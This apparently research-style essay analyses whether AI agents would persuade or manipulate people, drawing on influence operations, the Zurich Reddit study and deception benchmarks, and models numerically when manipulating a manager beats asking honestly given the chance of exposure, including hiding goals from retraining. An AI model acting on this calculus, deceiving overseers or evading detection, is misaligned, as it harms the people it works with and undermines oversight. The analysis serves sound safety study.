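This is probably the Iranian network in Meta's report, since the follower count, false identities and tactics match. But Meta removed only 35 accounts, and although it says that AI generated some of the content, it doesn't say that agents ran the operation. The report also says that Meta hasn't yet seen hostile groups deploy agents "extensively at scale". The US officials may have had evidence that Meta lacked, or both may be right if agents ran a small network.

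A Meta spokesperson described the network's engagement as real but limited, according to Proto Thema's *Η Meta «ξήλωσε» ιρανικό δίκτυο προπαγάνδας που χρησιμοποιούσε AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Axios. The operators also wrote privately to public figures and media outlets proposing to work together, without success. An earlier Iranian network that Meta removed had about 300 accounts and pages, 41,000 Instagram followers and minimal engagement from real users, according to The Record. So the newer network did better with far fewer accounts. This engagement doesn't show that it persuaded anyone, because people who follow an anti-Republican meme page may well have disliked Republicans already.

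The interest behind Chinese campaigns is clearer than what they have achieved. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

The Times named the Israeli company as IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and joined online arguments about Israel's coming elections, posting both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to The Jerusalem Post, co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns" and that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked,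 and that the agents' comments hadn't boosted engagement much.

ynet, an Israeli news site, adds that according to Sellek the model chose the topics and wrote the texts without direct human involvement, and that in hindsight IntelEye should have told the platforms about the experiment. A Meta spokesperson called it an apparent attempt to create fake accounts across several platforms, and said Meta's automatic systems had removed most of them.

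Posting on both sides is consistent with Sellek's explanation, though a firm that wanted to build up accounts for later use might do the same. The dispute is about purpose, and the people who read the comments met the same fake accounts either way. His report of poor results deserves some caution too, because a company that denies running an influence campaign has a reason to play down its influence. (The Israeli network in Meta's report may be a different operation. Meta doesn't name IntelEye, and Israel isn't on its list of targeted countries.)

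### Swarms in simulation and in forecasts

Researchers worry more about AI agents that work as a team than about a thousand accounts that comment separately. At the University of Southern California, a group that includes Luca Luceri simulated a social network in which AI agents promoted a candidate. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, an instruction as short as "support candidate A" was enough for the agents to develop a joint strategy without a script. The simulation is evidence that such agents need little direction, but it doesn't show whether people would believe them, because no real voters took part. The details are also uncertain because they come from a secondhand summary on the company's website.

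A policy paper by Schroeder and colleagues, published in *Science* in January 2026, forecasts how AI-run influence campaigns might develop into "swarms". SciTechDaily's *The AI Threat You’ll Never See Coming Is Already Talking to You* (2026) describes a swarm as a set of AI personas that enter real communities, build credibility over time and keep their stories consistent across thousands of profiles. The personas test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work. Large swarms of this kind have "not yet been fully realized".

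The forecast matters here because a swarm would mainly create the impression that everyone already agrees. People can absorb that impression while scrolling past, so the swarm wouldn't need to hold a conversation with each of them. The three invented letter-writers persuaded the data-processing agent's manager in a similar way, on a smaller scale. The swarm would still have to get into people's feeds and look human for months, and its success could undermine it. Kevin Leyton-Brown, one of the paper's authors, expects people to trust unknown voices online less as a result, and celebrities to gain influence.

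### An audience that had asked for an argument

The best evidence that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory comes from the University of Zurich's covert test on Reddit, in which some of the AI accounts claimed false identities. The researchers used GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the AI accounts seem to have ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The same model reached only about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test, where contractors rated written arguments like those on the forum.

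The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, and some had discussed painful subjects with an AI that claimed to have lived through them. After a backlash, the researchers dropped the study. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, because anyone using AI persuasion for a serious illegitimate purpose would probably lie too.

People who post on r/ChangeMyView have already agreed to read replies and consider changing their minds, so the AI accounts started with an attentive audience. If most users there rarely change anyone's mind, an account could also reach the 98th percentile with a fairly modest success rate. The gap between the 78th and 98th percentiles may come from the invented identities, from the difference between contractors' ratings and real users' reactions, or from better use of the model, and the test doesn't separate these explanations.

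The Reddit users do resemble the people an AI agent already works with. The manager in the data-processing example reads the agent's messages as part of the job, so the agent doesn't have to get past the stage at which Parsi's chatbot lost more than 98% of its audience. Neither does a chatbot whose users open it every day to ask for advice. For such agents, the low response rates of political campaigns are a poor guide, and the experiments may be a better one.

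### From no visible effect to no effect

Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies doesn't translate into persuasion in the real world, but his evidence supports a narrower claim. If each of Parsi's 400 conversations had worked as well as those in the US experiment, about 16 people would have switched candidate. At the same rate, Vector's 35,000 conversations would have moved about 1,400 people, spread across all its clients' races. Effects that small wouldn't be visible in polls or election results, so we can't use either to judge whether the chatbots persuaded the people who talked to them. Measuring that would take a field experiment, such as texting a random half of a voter list and later surveying both halves.

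He also says that he sees many bots on Twitter but no sign that they persuade anyone, and mentions that the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. This is weak evidence that bots are unpersuasive, because people recognise only the ones that fail to pass as human.

Any count of known operations misses successes that went undetected. Meta finds networks mainly through technical signals and account behavior, so the ones it catches are probably worse than average at hiding, but not necessarily at writing. A huge undetected success seems unlikely, because it is hard to influence millions of people without a large and visible presence. A small one, aimed at a few officials in private messages, could easily escape notice.

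The campaigns may also have used the models badly. Convos's chatbots introduce themselves in a sentence and then ask a question, and they can use only material the campaign has supplied. These choices make sense for a campaign that doesn't want to annoy voters or spread falsehoods, but they leave little room for the long, fact-filled messages that gave AI its lead over expert persuaders in the experiments. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage".

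Using AI better would help, but it may not help much with getting attention. A voter who deletes the first text won't see the second, however good it is. Simon thinks being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and such bottlenecks will limit these systems for the foreseeable future. The response rates support him on attention. They are weaker evidence of how long the limit will last, because swarms and everyday assistants would get attention differently from text messages.

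In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the number and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. That seems right for the covert operations, because there is good evidence about what they produce, patchy evidence about who sees it, and almost no evidence about whether it changes minds.

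Linch's article for Forethought gives the most explicit overall estimate, placing current AI persuasion somewhere between the median person and the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. Linch is moderately uncertain, and gives more weight to a general impression of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch also defines persuasion broadly to include capturing attention, which the AI did not have to do in the experiments. This helps explain why the estimate looks low beside the AI's lead over champion debaters. If persuasion means only changing the mind of someone who is already listening, the estimate is probably too low.

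## Persuasion compared with an agent's other options

An agent that could persuade people might still have a better way to reach its goal. Predicting whether it would start a persuasion project therefore requires comparing the project with the agent's other options.

### The value of a project

A simple formula for the value *U* of a project is

$$U = pG - c - dL$$

Here *p* is the chance that the project delivers, *G* is the value of what it delivers, and *c* is the value of what it uses up, including time, computing power and anything else the agent would rather keep. *d* is the chance of exposure, meaning that people who can stop or punish the project discover it, and *L* is what the agent loses if they do. The probabilities are the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong.

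An agent may reject a project even if its *U* is positive, because the project has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best option the agent gives up by choosing it. An agent that weighs its options will reject a project worth 15 if it could do something worth 20 instead.

Suppose the data-processing agent wants its manager to approve a larger budget, and the approval is worth 100 to it. It can stay within its task, ask openly, or manipulate the manager, for instance by inventing colleagues who endorse the request. All the numbers are illustrative.

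| Option | *p* | *G* | *c* | *d* | *L* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within the task | – | – | – | – | – | 20 |
| Ask openly | 0.3 | 100 | 1 | 0 | – | 29 |
| Manipulate the manager | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 0.3 | 100 | 15 |

With these numbers, the agent would ask rather than manipulate. Manipulation works more often, which adds 20 to the agent's expected gain, but carrying it out subtracts 4 more than asking does, and the risk of exposure subtracts another 30.

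The agent might choose differently if exposure were less likely. Manipulation would be worth 45 without any risk, and each percentage point of *d* lowers that by 1. It is therefore worth more than staying within the task when *d* is below 0.25, and more than asking, which is worth 29, when *d* is below 0.16. Between those two values, manipulation would be the agent's best option if it couldn't ask.

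Being able to ask may only delay the manipulation, though. If *d* is 0.2, manipulation is worth 25 and the agent asks first. If the manager refuses, the agent can get 20 by staying within its task or 25 by manipulating. In practice, a refusal would probably change these numbers too, because a manager who has just refused is harder to win over and may wonder why three colleagues suddenly support the request.

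The size of the loss matters as much as the chance of it. At the original *d* of 0.3, manipulation would beat asking if *L* were below about 53. *L* should include the approval itself if the manager would withdraw it after discovering the trick, but *L* may still be small for an agent that has little left to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that threatening further penalties would hardly deter a future AI system that already expects its owners to switch it off.

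A formal model in *Epistemic Traps* (2026) has the same kind of threshold. An agent compares the payoff for honesty, *V<sub>H</sub>*, with what it expects from deception, given its belief θ about the chance of getting caught. If it gets *V<sub>S</sub>* when deception succeeds and *V<sub>F</sub>* when it fails, the two options are equally good at

$$\theta^* = \frac{V_S - V_H}{V_S - V_F}$$

In the budget example, manipulation is worth 45 if it isn't exposed and minus 55 if it is, and asking is worth 29, so the threshold is again a 0.16 probability of exposure. The model also allows for agents that can hold only some beliefs about this risk. An agent whose possible beliefs all lie below the threshold is "structurally overconfident" and will always prefer to deceive, while one whose possible beliefs all lie above it will stay honest even when a lie would go undetected. Monitoring therefore deters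 such agents only if they believe they are likely enough to be caught.

Carlsmith's comparison of a rogue option with the best alternative, described earlier, works in much the same way. His "ambition" corresponds to *G*, and an agent's dislike of lying can count as part of *c*. The formula here separates exposure from failure because a project can fail without being discovered, or succeed and be discovered later. Carlsmith recognises part of this difference in his example of the employee who might steal from her company. She loses little if she can't break into the payment system and nobody notices, but much more if she gets caught.

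He also distinguishes two alternatives to going rogue. The agent can do its task the way people want, or it can stay out of serious trouble without doing so. An agent that spends the week writing honest but unwanted appeals for a larger budget, instead of processing data, would be taking the second option, so honest persuasion can waste an operator's money without being a rogue option.

The formula also shows how much a good honest case reduces the appeal of manipulation. Suppose the agent compiles accurate figures on how long jobs have waited, which raises *p* to 0.4 and *c* to 3. The honest case is then worth 37, so manipulation would beat it only if *d* were below 0.08. If the figures don't support the request, the agent can't make this case.

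### The main options

The same reasoning applies to the other ways an agent could get something that people control. The table gives rough judgments about typical cases.

| Option | What it needs from people | Speed | How easily people notice | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Nothing beyond the access it already has | As fast as the task allows | Easily, since they expect to see it | Usually, by rejecting or redoing the work |
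| Open request or bargain | Agreement from someone with authority | Minutes to weeks | At once | Usually, by withdrawing the agreement |
| Earning money | Customers, and someone to hold the money | Often weeks or longer | Fairly easily, from payment records | Partly, through refunds or seizure |
| Unauthorised technical action | Often nothing | Seconds to days | Depends on logs and monitoring | Sometimes, but lost data or secrets may be gone for good |
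| Waiting | Only that they leave the agent running and unchanged | Slow | Hardly at all | Yes, unless the chance passes or they replace the agent |
| Honest persuasion | Attention and a willingness to reconsider | Minutes for one person, months for many | Easily | Yes, people can change their minds again |
| Manipulation | Attention and trust, and often a failure to check | Much the same | With difficulty, until somebody checks | People can correct the belief, but lost trust is hard to restore |

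**Honest work** has the lowest risk and is often enough. If the data-processing agent can rewrite its program to need half the computing power, a larger budget becomes less valuable to it, which lowers *G* for both asking and manipulation.

**An open request** seems to have almost no downside in the worked case, but it reveals what the agent wants. That is harmless when the agent wants a larger budget for its assigned jobs. An agent with a goal that its developers would train away risks much more, because the request itself could lead to retraining. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that people could grant agents the autonomy they explicitly request, with the long-term aim of giving them rights such as self-ownership and the ability to make contracts. This would make asking more likely to succeed. But the proposal acknowledges that giving AI systems legal rights in response to signs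 that their goals conflict with people's looks risky.

**Earning money** is a normal part of the job for an agent that works for a charity or a shop, and the money belongs to the employer. An agent would find it harder to keep money for its own purposes. Salib and Goldstein explain that current law treats AI systems as property, so an owner may take whatever a system earns. The agent would have to hide the money or persuade someone to hold it.

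**Unauthorised technical action** means using access or resources that nobody has allowed the agent to use. It can be much faster than persuasion, and it doesn't require anyone's agreement. However, an agent that could succeed this way may still be unlikely to. Carlsmith remarks that a person might be able to rob the local drug store and get away with it, but the difficulty still affects whether robbing it is worthwhile. An agent might also forge a manager's approval, but that wouldn't make the manager agree with it. An agent can combine technical action with persuasion, for example by talking an employee into giving it access.

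**Waiting** is the option least likely to attract attention, but software companies routinely replace older products, as Salib and Goldstein point out. An agent that waits for a better opportunity may no longer exist when one comes, and its replacement may not share its goals.

*Partial value takeover without world takeover*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that an AI with unusual values will often do better by promoting them than by hiding them until it can seize power. For example, an AI that wants things near the letter X to have red vertical stripes could promote this by designing a logo, making videos or inventing slang. The essay suggests that controlling 1% of the world might bring about 1% of the future's value. If so, a small but likely gain in influence can be worth more than a tiny chance of controlling everything.

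This is a good argument against assuming that an ambitious agent will always hide, but it is less convincing when developers can still retrain the agent. Unlike a person who blogs about strange opinions, an AI that reveals strange values may lose them to retraining. The essay itself says that AIs which promote their values would be much more visible than AIs that lie in wait. Developers who noticed a harmless taste for stripes might leave it alone, but they would probably remove a more threatening goal.

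### Reasons to choose persuasion, and reasons not to

Persuasion has an advantage over many of an agent's other options because agents are usually allowed to talk. A company may prevent an agent from changing its own budget but still expect it to write to the person who sets that budget. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that leaders will get much of their information through AI advisers, for example as summaries of documents and conversations. Such an adviser could influence a decision by choosing what to leave out. It would be unlikely to be caught because a selective summary may look like an ordinary one.

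The essay also suggests why human advisers with bad aims haven't done more damage. They found it hard to influence many decision-makers, and the decision-makers did nearly all the important thinking themselves. These limits might not apply if many leaders relied heavily on the same AI model.

Messages also take little effort to send, so persuasion can be worth trying even when it probably won't work. And some goals can't be reached in any other way. A donor's lasting support or a board's confidence depends on what people think, so an agent can't secure it just by writing good code.

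On the other hand, people respond slowly. An agent can test its code and learn within seconds whether a change worked, while a manager may take days to answer an email. The answer can also be hard to interpret, since a polite reply may mean that the manager agrees or just wants to end the conversation. The agent may therefore have only a vague idea of *p*, and it will learn slowly from its mistakes.

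Rivals can also argue back. Suppose another department wants the same money and its agent writes to the same manager. If that cuts manipulation's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, the value of manipulation falls from 15 to minus 5. The rival also has a reason to check the endorsements, so *d* would probably rise too.

People disagree about whether persuasive AI will give anyone an advantage. The essay *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that a modest edge may be enough, while a reader's reply considers what happens if AI "levels the persuasion field". Hackenburg and colleagues write, in the June version of their study of expert persuaders (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026), that highly persuasive AI could strengthen people who already have influence, or could help small charities and public defenders compete with richer opponents if it became cheap and widely available.

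An agent may also be better at something else. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith lists persuasion and manipulation alongside scientific research, engineering, and business, military and political strategy as tasks that can bring significant power. An agent that is good at several of these should choose the one that brings the most for the effort in its situation. A coding agent might be able to write a persuasive email but gain more by spending the same time on code. This matters less if the agent can easily run extra copies of itself, since one copy can write emails while another writes code. The agent is then limited by computing power, or by how much its manager will tolerate.

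### Gains from trade

An agent that has something people want can offer them a deal. Salib and Goldstein apply this idea to future AI systems that are roughly as capable as people but don't share their goals. They begin with a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other side. Attacks by humans include shutting an AI down or retraining it, and attacks by AIs include anything that stops people from pursuing their goals.

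| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, but both end up with less if both attack than if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

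Courts can enforce small deals, though. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people provide some computing power, an AI invents a vaccine, and each side gains 3 if both keep the deal. Without an enforceable contract, a side that cheats could gain 5 and leave the other with nothing, but a court that enforces the contract makes the cheater pay, which reduces the gain from cheating to 2. A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends trade, whereas continued trade would bring each side 5,001 after 1,667 honest deals.

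By the same argument, an agent has a reason not to manipulate people it expects to deal with again. In the budget example, an open request is worth 9 more than staying within the task. If the manager would ignore the agent's next ten requests after discovering the manipulation, that alone would add 90 to *L*. For an agent that will shut down for good next week, *L* might be only 10, and manipulation would be worth 42, compared with 29 for asking. Salib and Goldstein likewise say that cooperation in their model depends on the game having no fixed last round.

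They also claim that if the two sides cared less about later gains than earlier ones, they would just need more deals, but this isn't always true. If each deal is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, the total can't exceed 3/*r*, however many deals they make. With *r* at 0.06% the limit is 5,000, so at any higher rate trade is never worth as much as an attack. A small chance that each deal is the last has the same effect. Larger deals would make it easier for trade to match the value of an attack, but impatience and uncertainty could still undermine cooperation.

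The argument depends on people still having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they may, even if AIs become better at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can do either 100 units of research or 10 server repairs in an hour, while a person can do 1 unit of research or 5 repairs. For each repair, the AI gives up 10 units of research and the person gives up only 0.2. Both gain if the AI gives the person anything between 0.2 and 10 units of research in exchange for each repair. If the AI gets better at research, its time becomes more valuable and it has more reason to hire someone for repairs.

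Today's agents can't easily make such deals. According to Salib and Goldstein, current law lets the other party break a deal with an AI without penalty, and lets the AI's owner forbid any deal that doesn't benefit the owner. If the data-processing agent offers faster jobs now in return for a larger budget later, it can't enforce the manager's promise. This makes bargaining less useful and could make persuasion more attractive by comparison. But some cooperation doesn't need courts. Salib and Goldstein cite the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who argued that neighbours in close-knit communities often settle disputes through informal norms and reputation. An agent that works with the same manager every day is in a similar position, if the manager remembers how it behaved.

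*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) extends the case for restraint to an AI that is much stronger than people and could steal what they make. If people can move to a rival, an AI that takes too much will drive them away and reduce its own future income. People could also make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce only what they need to survive. Both responses require people to notice that the AI is taking something from them. Users of a manipulative chatbot may never notice, and some may prefer it to an honest one, so the threat of leaving protects people less from manipulation than from theft.

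Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a more serious reply to the argument from trade. A bargain only has to leave each side better off than if bargaining failed, so it can still leave one side worse off than if the two had never met. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each would expect 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more. If the AIs instead had a 90% chance of winning, humans would expect only 8% and the AIs 72%. A peaceful deal that gave humans 10% would then leave both sides better off than a war, although humans had everything before the AIs existed.

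In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them at least as well off as before only while they have leverage, either because the AI depends on what they supply or because they can cause it large enough losses. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive when people use them, so that people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before, and the AI keeps the other 80%. The AI would gain from that deal only if it would produce less than 80% of its full output without human help. If it needed no help, it would gain only if people could otherwise destroy more than a fifth of its output. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that people's leverage will shrink as AI becomes more capable.

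The leverage that protects people in this model also gives an agent a reason to manipulate them. An agent that depended on nobody and faced no threats would have little reason to bargain or manipulate. Mohseni cites Barnett, who argues that an AI that no longer needed people would have less reason to harm them. Current agents are far from that position because they run on computers that people own and can turn off.

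The argument from trade starts with agents whose goals conflict with people's. An agent without such a conflict would have no reason to fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that any plan involving confrontation leaves a fully aligned agent worse off by its own standards. An agent that puts slightly too much weight on its own reward might still have a small incentive to confront people. Something similar probably holds for manipulation, where the stakes are lower and a small conflict of goals may be enough to create an incentive.

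### How far current models weigh outcomes

The formula describes agents that compare likely outcomes before they act. Current models do this only in part.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks, found evidence that AI agents respond to incentives. The tasks in each pair were identical except that one added a reason to deceive: a reward, weak checking, a threat such as replacement after a missed deadline, or a conflict between honesty and another demand. In the formula, a reward raises *G* and weak checking lowers *d*, while a threat makes an honest report of failure less attractive. Most of the deception was about the agent's own work, such as claiming to have downloaded a file that didn't exist.

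In each of the three kinds of task, all nine models deceived more often when they had an added reason to. In long workflows, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 1.5% to 47.8%. But Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.3% of long workflows even without an added reason, so its behaviour seems to have depended less on what it stood to gain. These rates combine all four kinds of reason, so they don't show the effect of weaker checking alone.

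Xu and colleagues report that deception was less frequent in coding tasks, where tests can reveal a false claim. When they had a reason to deceive, the nine models did so in an average of about 37% of coding tasks, compared with 51% of tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results. But Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 deceived more often in coding tasks (64% and 68%) than in tool-reporting tasks (36% for both). Either they misjudged the risk of exposure or another factor had more influence on their behavior.

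Experiments with games also found deception that is hard to explain as a calculation. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents announced what they would do next turn and then often did something else. They broke 44% of their announcements even without permission to lie, and 65% when they had permission. Most of these broken announcements were bluffs or attacks on a target other than the one they had named. Promising peace and then attacking, which might seem the most useful lie, made up at most about 2% of announcements. The researchers compared announcements with later actions, so some of the broken ones may have been changes of plan.

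In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived most of the time by default. Permission to deceive made their messages more deceptive but didn't help them win more often. An agent that followed the formula would stop telling a lie that gained it nothing, although an agent with only one turn can't learn that the lie doesn't work.

A better test would also count the times an agent could gain by lying but doesn't. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) does this in games where agents make public promises, such as how many fish they will catch, and then choose what to do. It identifies the cases in which an agent would gain by breaking its promise, and records both the promises the agent breaks and the opportunities it misses. Frontier models often broke promises for their own benefit. An agent that misses many of these opportunities may value honesty, or may not have worked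 out that it could gain.

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) recommends treating AI agents as rational players anyway, arguing that this description will become more accurate as they improve. Agents may become better at comparing options, but it is less certain that they will compare them by expected gain alone. An agent that calculates well may still refuse to lie, or may keep flattering people after it no longer gains anything by doing so.

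## What poor results from small campaigns imply for large ones

Most AI-run campaigns so far have reached few people or had no visible effect. An agent that knew this, or that ran a small campaign of its own and gained nothing, might give up on persuasion, or it might conclude that the campaigns were too small. Which conclusion makes sense depends on how the gain from a project changes as more effort goes into it, which economists call returns to scale.

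With constant returns, twice the effort brings twice the gain. An agent that writes to donors picked at random should get roughly this result, since the second hundred donors are on average as generous as the first. With diminishing returns, twice the effort brings less than twice the gain, as when the agent writes to the most generous donors first. With increasing returns, it brings more than twice the gain. A threshold payoff is an extreme case of increasing returns, in which there is no gain until effort or support passes a certain level, as when a candidate in a two-way race needs more than half the vote to win office.

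### A steady project and an all-or-nothing one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of effort *s* costs an agent 1. In a steady project the gain is 10√*s*, so one unit brings 10 and four units bring 20. The net gain is

$$10\sqrt{s} - s$$

which is highest at 25 units, where the agent gains 50 and pays 25. Beyond that point, another unit brings in less than it costs.

Suppose the agent's messages work less well, and the gain is only 1.5√*s*. The best size and the net gain both fall to about 0.6 units. In general, if the gain is *k*√*s*, both are *k*²/4. An agent that finds its messages half as effective as it expected should cut the project to a quarter of its planned size.

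In the second kind of project, the gain is 0 below 40 units and 100 from there on.

| Effort | Steady project, net | Weak steady project, net | Threshold project, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 9 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 25 units | 25 | −17.5 | −25 |
| 40 units | 23.2 | −30.5 | 60 |

A one-unit trial of the threshold project loses 1, but the full project is the most profitable entry in the table. Stopping at 25 units is much worse than doing nothing or continuing to 40.

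Real thresholds are usually less abrupt. Marketing researchers often draw an S-shaped curve, on which extra effort brings little at first, then a lot, then less again. Berger and Weinberg conclude in *Concave or S-Shaped Sales Response to Advertising* that even on such a curve, the most profitable level of spending is where returns are already diminishing. While returns are still increasing, each unit brings more than the one before, so if the last unit was worth its cost, the next one will be too. An agent that knew its returns were still increasing would therefore either continue or never have started.

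Large projects also carry more risk of exposure, because more people see them and they leave more traces. Suppose the risk rises by 1.25 percentage points with each unit, reaching 50% at 40 units, and the agent would lose 120 if exposed. The expected loss at 40 units is then 60, which cancels the net gain of the threshold project. The steady project still yields a net gain under the same risk, but at a smaller size. With the expected loss included, each unit now subtracts 2.5 from the gross gain, so the best size falls from 25 units to 4 and the net gain from 25 to 10. The agent can't scale down the threshold project in this way, because a smaller version gains nothing.

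An honest campaign has much less to fear from exposure, but it can still alienate people. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that in both the United States and the United Kingdom, political outreach that tried to persuade people made them more inclined to avoid future campaigns and gave them a worse opinion of the organisation behind it. This harm grows with the number of people a campaign contacts, whether or not it persuades them.

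### What an agent can learn from a failed trial

An agent usually won't know which kind of project it faces. Suppose it thinks there is a 1/2 chance that returns are steady, a 1/4 chance that there is a threshold at 40 units, and a 1/4 chance that persuasion never works on these people. It runs a one-unit trial. If returns are steady, the trial brings in 12.5 with probability 4/5 and nothing otherwise, which gives the average of 10 used above. In the other two cases, the trial always fails.

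| | Steady returns | Threshold | Never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the trial | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance that the trial fails | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Probability after a failure | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Net gain from 40 units | 23.2 | 60 | −40 |
| Net gain from 1 unit | 9 | −1 | −1 |

The overall chance of failure is 60%. Steady returns contribute 10 percentage points of that, and the threshold and the hopeless case contribute 25 each. After a failure, the probability of steady returns is therefore 1/6, and the probability of each of the other two is 5/12.

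Before the trial, a 40-unit project was worth about 16.6 on average and a one-unit project was worth 4. After the failure, those values fall to about 12.2 and 0.7. The failure weakens the case for the large project, which is still much better than another small one.

After a second failed trial, another small project would be worth about minus 0.6, so the agent should stop running them, while the large one would still be worth about 10.5. The large project's value never falls below 10, however many small trials fail. Small trials always fail both if there is a threshold and if the effort is hopeless, so they can't help the agent tell these two cases apart.

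This result depends heavily on the starting beliefs. Suppose the agent had given the threshold only a 1/8 chance and the hopeless case 3/8. The large project would have been worth about 4.1 before the trial and minus 8.6 after it, so a single failure would have ruled it out. Once small trials have made steady returns very unlikely, the large project is worth running only if the agent gives the threshold at least a 2/5 chance. An agent with no particular reason to believe in a threshold shouldn't infer one from the failure of its small efforts.

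An agent could tell the two cases apart by checking what people think after the trial, as well as whether it got what it wanted. If it needs the votes of five out of nine board members and persuades one, it has gained nothing yet, but it has learned that persuasion works on at least one member. Checking opinions helps when the payoff has a threshold, as in a vote, but helps less when people don't respond until the effort is large.

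### Repeating a message and reaching more people

A campaign can grow by contacting the same people more often or by contacting more people, and the returns are likely to differ. Repetition seems to have diminishing returns. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which a second round of partisan editorials added less than the first, and another suggesting that repetition may add nothing.

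Baum and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of repetition, with Americans who read about legalising marijuana in two surveys a week apart. Some read an article from Fox News or MSNBC both times, and others read one about grocery shopping the first time. They could only narrow the effect of two Fox articles to between −4.6 and 5.9 times the effect of one, which is too wide a range to show whether the second article added anything. The first survey had 7,393 respondents, but no combination of two assigned articles had more than 148 readers. They calculate that a study would need an unrealistic number of people to distinguish the effect of two articles from the effect of one.

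An agent with a small campaign would have the same problem. It might learn whether its messages work at all, but little about how their effect changes with quantity. A chatbot that already talks to millions of people could in principle find out, because it has the sample the researchers lacked.

Repetition can also backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those biased against scientific authority found the messages harder to follow and more exhausting to read, and became less likely to support climate action. Those biased in favour of it responded in the opposite way. A campaign that repeated its messages to both groups could change many people's views but leave average support the same.

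Reaching more people looks more promising. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each person. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If so, a campaign with a poor result may have had ordinary messages and a tiny audience.

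The agent would still need an audience, and buying or building one may become more expensive as the campaign grows. Hackenburg and colleagues think quantity may matter more than quality for mass persuasion, but they also point out that platforms control access through logins and identity checks. They expect digital spaces to become more secure as AI gets more powerful. An AI that controls a platform and could manipulate its recommendations wouldn't face this obstacle. Tadepalli, who argues that AI persuasion has failed outside the laboratory, deliberately leaves out that case.

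### What a larger election campaign would gain

More reach doesn't help much if the gain per person is close to zero. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled the results of 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine of their own, in which canvassers from a national organisation talked to voters at their doors. When campaigns contacted voters within two months of a general election, the average effect on vote choice was indistinguishable from zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that such contact persuades one voter in 800, and they think the evidence allows at most one in 175.

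At those rates, contacting a million voters would win about 1,250 or 5,700 votes, which could decide a very close race. But the true effect may also be zero, in which case no number of contacts would help. That is the third possibility in the worked example, and these experiments are a reason to take it seriously.

Contact more than two months before the election was one exception. It seemed to move voters by about 2 percentage points on average when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had gone by election day. Campaigns also gained about 3 points in votes on ballot measures, such as a proposed tax. Kalla and Broockman report clear effects in primary elections too, but their pooled average of about 4.5 points is uncertain enough to be compatible with zero.

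They attribute the pattern to what voters already know. Near a general election, voters have heard the main arguments from the news, and most can decide how to vote from the party label on the ballot. They have no such label to guide them on ballot measures or in primaries. An agent's request for a larger computing budget has no party label either, so results from ballot measures may be a better guide to it than those from general elections, although a manager can have fixed views about spending.

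All these experiments predate modern language models, and an AI that argues well for nine minutes might do better than a canvasser with a script. But the finding about early contact applies whenever the effect of persuasion fades, and most of the effect of AI conversations fades.

Some people can also respond to a campaign whose average effect is zero. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that their partner, Working America, ran large field experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find groups of persuadable voters. These voters remained persuadable until election day. In one state, concentrating on them produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the usual targeting by polls, experience and intuition. The method worked only in some elections and required a lot of money and skill.

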